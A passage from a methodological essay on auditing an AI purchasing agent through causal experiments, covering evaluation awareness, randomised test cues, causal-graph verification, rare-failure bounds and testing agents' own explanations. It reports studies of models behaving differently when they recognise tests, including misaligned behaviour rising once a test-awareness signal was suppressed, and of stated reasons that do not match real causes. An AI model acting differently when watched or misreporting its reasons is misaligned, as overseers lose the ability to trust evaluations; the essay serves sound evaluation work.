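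Knecht and colleagues avoid this problem by intervening on the words, but an agent may still treat the situation as a test after they delete the sentence that says so. Montoya, Haskins and Adams demonstrated this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using models trained to write code in a particular style more often in test-like situations. After they removed every detectable mention of a test from one model's reasoning, its use of the style still differed by 7.0 points between test and ordinary situations. The remaining gap in a smaller model was 65.3 points. Because these models were trained to behave this way, the figures are little evidence of how common silent recognition is elsewhere.

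Interventions on activations have produced larger effects. According to the Longterm Wiki, when Anthropic suppressed an internal signal related to testing in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which the model said it was being tested fell from about 80% to between 0 and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* presents these results as what one would expect if recognising tests had been restraining the model. Feng and colleagues' result suggests that the suppressed signal may also have contributed directly to good behaviour.

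The evidence is strongest for refusals. Announcing a safety test clearly increases refusals, at least in the mid-sized models Garg and colleagues tested. The written mention of a test seems to have little influence of its own. Nobody has a reliable measure of how much silent recognition changes behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating the effect of stated recognition on unsanctioned behaviour, but found that their data did not provide strong evidence. For purchases, the closest evidence comes from the experiment on company purchasing, where an announcement had average effects below one point.

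### Realistic tests, random cues and real orders

The simplest remedy is to give the agent less reason to suspect a test, and ordinary tasks seem to arouse little suspicion. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) gave agents routine work with tools and searched all their reasoning for words associated with benchmarks and experiments. One model never referred to a test in 35,095 pieces of reasoning, and another did so in 37 of 44,240. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic. An auditor of the purchasing agent should therefore start by making the request plausible, for example by asking for printer paper in the quantities the company normally buys. Making the web page look realistic may matter less.

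Even in realistic tests, agents will sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so the auditor can also flip a coin before each run to decide whether the page carries a mild test cue, such as a web address containing the word "demo". Suppose the sponsored label adds 8 points without the cue and 4 points with it, and the agent recognises 20% of runs without the cue and 60% with it. Both results fit (1 − q)δ with δ = 10, so the estimated effect for real orders is 10 points. Detecting the 4-point difference takes about 19,600 runs by the earlier formula for interactions.

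This estimate depends on q, which is hard to measure when the agent recognises tests without saying so. If the agent recognises every run as a test anyway, the cue will make no difference, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that recognition is not a problem.

The auditor also needs to compare the edit to the cue with a baseline edit of similar size. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) made this comparison, using placebo edits, for models that judge whether an agent's action is safe. In the original data, GPT-5.6 Luna's decisions differed by 10.48 points between cases with and without a certain marker. When the researchers changed only the marker, the average difference was 0.00 points (interval −3.13 to 3.17). The original gap had come from other differences between the cases. The same edit did affect a Claude Haiku model, so the auditor has to repeat the check for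 each agent.

Data from actual use avoid the problem more directly. The Longterm Wiki reports that OpenAI built evaluations from production data in December 2025 and found that recognition was far less common than in its pre-release tests. *claude knows when youre testing it*, by jeibros, describes an analysis that translated Claude's activations into words. The analysis found unspoken recognition in under 1% of real conversations and in 16% to 26% of safety-test transcripts. If the safety-test rates applied to the purchasing agent and the dilution assumptions held, an audit would need 1.4 to 1.8 times as many runs as the standard formula gives.

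A company can also randomise factors in real orders. If Alder and Birch are both acceptable suppliers, its software can randomly choose which one the agent sees first. At 50 orders a week, collecting 784 orders takes about 16 weeks. The company can then compare the effect of position on these orders with the effect in the audit. A difference could arise because the agent recognises the test or because a factor is missing from the list. Saving the pages from real orders and rerunning them in the test environment would help to separate the two explanations, because the agent would then see the same pages in both settings.

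Real orders work well for studying harmless factors such as page position. They are much less useful for learning how the agent would respond to pages that contain instructions to break the company's rules, because such pages are rare and a company would not want to show them to an agent that can spend the company's money.

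## Checking a causal account of an agent's choices

Checking a causal account of an agent's choices, whether it comes from a finished audit or from the agent's own explanation of a purchase, can take much less work than an audit. The account implies how experiments should turn out, so the checker needs to run only those that would expose a mistake.

### Confirming a causal graph

Choo and colleagues worked out how many single-variable interventions it takes to confirm a proposed graph. Once observational data have settled the direction of some edges, the number depends on the graph's *covered edges*. An edge is covered if the two variables it connects have the same direct causes, not counting the edge itself.

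Reversing a covered arrow leaves every independence in the observational data unchanged, so the checker cannot learn the arrow's direction from those data. To find it, the checker has to set the variable at one end and leave the other free. Once the checker knows the directions of the covered arrows, the directions of all the others follow. The *verification number* is therefore the size of the smallest set of variables that includes at least one end of every covered arrow.

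Choo and colleagues illustrate this with a network shaped like a windmill. In a marketplace version, page position is linked to seven other features. Six form three linked pairs: rating and reviews, price and free shipping, and badge and best-seller claim. The seventh, the sponsored label, is linked only to position. Both accounts below fit the same observational data.

| | Account A | Account B |
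|---|---|---|
| Where the arrows start | The label influences position, which influences the other six | Rating influences position and reviews, and position influences everything except rating |
| Covered arrows | label → position, rating → reviews, price → free shipping, badge → best-seller claim | rating → position, position → reviews, price → free shipping, badge → best-seller claim |
| Smallest set that touches them all | label, rating, price, badge | position, price, badge |
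| Interventions needed | 4 | 3 |

In account A, the arrow from position to rating is not covered, because the label has an arrow to position but not to rating. The data fit 64 graphs. The 16 that start from the label or from position take four interventions to confirm, and the other 48 take three.

A checker who can set many variables at once needs only one experiment to confirm any graph. Covered arrows never form a ring, so the checker can split the variables into two groups with every covered arrow running between the groups, then set all the variables in one group. For account B, setting position, price and badge together is enough. If all sixteen variables in the purchasing example were linked to one another, finding the graph could take four experiments, but confirming it would take one.

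These results assume unlimited runs and no hidden common causes. A failed check shows only that the account is wrong, so the checker may still have to search for the right one.

Sometimes only a few arrows matter, such as those between reviews and the badge. *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) gives a fast method for finding the fewest interventions that confirm a chosen set of arrows. The gap between checking and searching can be much larger than when every arrow matters. In some graphs, one intervention confirms all the chosen arrows, but someone without the account may have to intervene on at least one of the two variables that each chosen arrow connects.

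One randomised experiment is enough to find the direct causes of a single decision, so checking an existing account of those causes doesn't reduce the number of experiments, though it does reduce the number of runs. Detecting a 10-point effect takes about 1,430 runs when all fifteen factors are tested, and about 1,115 when only the four named in the account are tested. Testing only those four doesn't show whether the account left anything out.

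### The claim that nothing else matters

If a price change repeatedly switches the agent's choice on a single page, price matters. No experiment can rule out every other cause, because some untested change might switch the choice too. The checker can only put an upper limit on how often untested changes would do so.

Suppose the agent always makes the same choice on the same page. The checker draws 300 pages at random, makes one random change to each, always to something the account treats as irrelevant, and finds that the choice never changes. If such changes switched the choice at a rate p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the checker can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n trials, the limit is

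1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. Doctors use this approximation, the *rule of three*, for complications that have not yet occurred, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes. Smaller limits quickly become expensive: *R-BED* (2026) gives 29 trials for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

A test that finds no failures is weak evidence that rare failures don't occur. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true rate of one harmful output per 1,000 prompts would pass a 313-prompt safety test without a failure 73% of the time.

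The 300 trials also have to be independent. If they consist of 30 runs on each of ten wordings, the checker may have learned about only ten wordings. The upper limit on the share of wordings that matter is then 26%.

The limit applies only to the kinds of pages and changes that the checker sampled. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports this well. It set a 20% tolerance in advance for false detections by an automated evaluator. The test found none in 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%, and the paper states that this claim does not cover other kinds of components.

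Most agents' choices vary from run to run, so a changed choice is weak evidence by itself. The checker has to estimate the change in Alder's share. If the share is near 50%, estimating the change to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 38,400 runs.

Another approach is to investigate a random sample of real orders and record the main cause of each choice. If many causes turn up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next order has a new cause is the number of causes seen exactly once, divided by the number of orders sampled. With eight such causes in 200 orders, the estimate is 4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives upper limits on the chance of encountering a new type of failure. These limits stay valid even if the tester checks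 them after every session.

### When all the accounts share a mistake

A checker with several rival accounts can test the agent on pages where the accounts predict different choices, then discard the accounts that predicted wrongly. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure that stops when all the remaining accounts predict the same response to every permitted intervention. If the true account was among the candidates, those predictions are correct, even for interventions that nobody ran.

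The procedure was tested on 18 image-recognition networks. Each image contained three handwritten digits, and in ordinary images larger digits were redder, so a network could succeed by using either shape or colour. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, and its guarantee held in all 1,728 runs where the true account was among the candidates.

Three of the networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate account relied on. All the candidates gave this unit the same role, so the procedure had no basis for testing it. In the widest set of tests that allowed changes to the unit, 97% of runs ended with an invalid guarantee. Twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of these invalid guarantees.

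Suppose a causal account is wrong about a share ρ of interventions. To catch the error with probability 1 − β, the checker needs about ln(1/β)/ρ random tests, which is about 300 for ρ = 1% and β = 5%. Someone comparing "the agent follows price" with "the agent follows the badge" should reserve part of the test budget for random pages and write down each account's predictions before running the tests.

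### Comparing an agent with a model or with its next version

Some accounts include a full model, with a graph and all its probabilities. Acharya and colleagues studied how to test whether such a model fits, which statisticians call *goodness-of-fit testing*. Their test should accept the model if it matches the agent exactly, and reject it if the two differ by more than ε under at least one intervention. The difference is the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and the agent give to any event.

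The test needs a known graph in which each variable has few direct causes and hidden causes link variables only in small groups. For n variables, it takes a number of interventions proportional to log n, with about n/ε² runs each. Learning the model from scratch takes about n²/ε⁴ runs per intervention. For sixteen variables and an ε of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the test takes 1,600 runs per intervention and learning takes 2.56 million.

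Suppose each variable has at most d direct causes. In each intervention, the checker leaves each variable free with probability 1/(d + 1) and otherwise sets it to a random value. With enough interventions, the checker sees how every small group of variables responds to every combination of values of its direct causes, and compares these responses with the model's predictions, one group at a time. Acharya and colleagues prove that if the model and the agent differ by more than ε under any intervention, they also differ detectably on at least one of these groups.

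For two-valued variables with up to three direct causes and no hidden causes, the ignored constants multiply the number of interventions by at least 72 and the number of runs by about 27. The test also assumes that the graph is correct. If the model's graph lacks an arrow from the badge to the choice but the agent does respond to the badge, the guarantee no longer applies.

The same method can compare an agent before and after an update when nobody has a model of either version. The auditor runs the same interventions on both versions and doesn't need to know the graph, only limits on the number of direct causes and the size of the hidden-cause groups. The numbers of interventions and runs stay about the same, but the calculations take longer.

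For the purchasing agent, it is simpler to randomise the fifteen factors for both versions and check whether each factor's effect has changed. Such a change is an interaction between the factor and the version, so detecting one of 10 points takes 3,136 runs across the two versions, or about 5,720 after correcting for fifteen tests.

Acharya and colleagues warn that their goodness-of-fit test may reject a model that is nearly right, and they leave a more tolerant test as an open problem. Two versions of a language model are unlikely to behave identically, so a large enough test will probably find some difference. A company deciding whether to install an update would learn more from estimates of the size of each change, with confidence intervals, than from being told only that the versions differ.

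### Testing an explanation by removing the cited cause

If an agent explains that it chose Alder because Alder was cheaper, the checker can remove the price difference and run the order again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this kind of test for unexpected behaviour by language models. They collected 30 responses to each prompt, then had a second model pick out odd behaviour and try roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, with 30 new responses for each edit.

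In one case, Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a short random-number function whose parameters were named "max" and "min", although its results could exceed "max". The model made this error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference, which ruled out that code as an explanation. An investigation cost about $2, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

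The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by at most 15. They dropped everything in between, which makes the test easier than a real audit. A claim counted as false can still describe a real effect. With 30 responses on each side, the 95% margin of error can reach 25 points, so a badge that changes the rate by 10 points would usually be counted as false.

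They then tested whether tools that read a model's activations help another model judge these claims. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and Gemma 3 as the subject, the score was 0.814 without tools and 0.808 to 0.812 with them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tools often picked up both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

A separate test used planted cues. In one version, a user described a real dispute and added an opinion about who was at fault. The researchers kept the cases in which the model agreed with the user, then removed the opinion to see whether the verdict changed. For each model, they collected 150 cases in which the verdict changed and 150 in which it did not. They then asked whether removing the opinion would change the verdict.

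| Who answered | Answered "yes" when the opinion had mattered | Answered "yes" when it had not | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on such claims | 82% | 9% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, judging Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 78% |

Without the balanced set, the untrained Qwen3-8B could look perfect, because it always said the opinion had mattered and so was right every time it had. Claude Opus 4.8 also blamed the user's opinion every time when the researchers asked it openly why the other model had reached its verdict. An auditor who tests the purchasing agent's explanations should therefore include orders on which Alder was cheaper but would have won even without the lower price.

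The training used results from earlier prompt edits. Karvonen and colleagues also trained one model on data about a second model, and it predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model did after the same training. They found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour, so an agent's account of itself needs the same testing as anyone else's account of it.

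A stated reason can also be plausible but incomplete. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first. Its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's position clearly affected the choice, though its fame may have too.

Removing the cited cause can also make a good explanation look wrong if another feature on the page would have been enough on its own to produce the same choice. The checker has to remove that other feature before testing the one the agent cited.

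### What an audit report should state

A count of interventions means little without knowing what was counted and how. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that the counts in several AI developers' safety results were not interchangeable. One counted repeated attempts at a single task. Another counted tasks, each with 30 attempts, and a third counted a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts worked. Some reported 0% without a denominator.

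For the purchasing agent, a usable report would contain entries like these.

| What the report should state | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Which of fifteen factors directly cause the choice between Alder and Birch |
| Agent | Model version, instructions, tools, randomness setting and starting memory |
| Count | One experiment that sets fifteen factors, with 1,430 runs |
| Settings and odds | Badge present in half the runs, drawn independently of the other factors |
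| Source of the pages | Random sample of last year's orders, with a different wording in each run |
| Smallest detectable effect | 10 points, with 80% power after correcting for fifteen tests |
| Assumptions | No factor's effects cancel out on average |
| Missing runs | 12 timed out, six with the badge and six without |
| Factors with no clear effect | "Few left" notice: +1 point, 95% interval −4 to +6 |

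The last entry is easy to leave out. The reports in Karvonen and colleagues' system list each refuted hypothesis with the edit that refuted it, so a reader can see which alternatives the investigator tried. For a sequential design, the report should also give the rules for choosing each experiment and for stopping.

### Signs of a faulty audit

Simple counts can reveal some faults. If a fair coin decides whether the badge appears in each of 784 runs, the badge should appear about 392 times, with a standard deviation of 14. If a report lists 450 runs with the badge, the script was probably broken or some runs went missing. A difference in the number of missing runs between settings is a warning even when few are missing in total.

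The auditor can also include a dummy factor that the agent never sees, such as a random mark in the log. It should look significant in only about 5% of audits. If it looks significant more often, the analysis is probably treating related runs as independent.

Very narrow margins of error are suspicious for the same reason when they come from testing only one wording, and so is an effect that wasn't compared with the effect of harmless rewording. Readers should also ask whether the auditor reworked the pages until the behaviour appeared. If the account claims that the agent never recognised the test, they should ask whether that claim relies only on what the agent wrote.

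A sound audit's findings, especially those about page position, can also go out of date if the developer updates the model.
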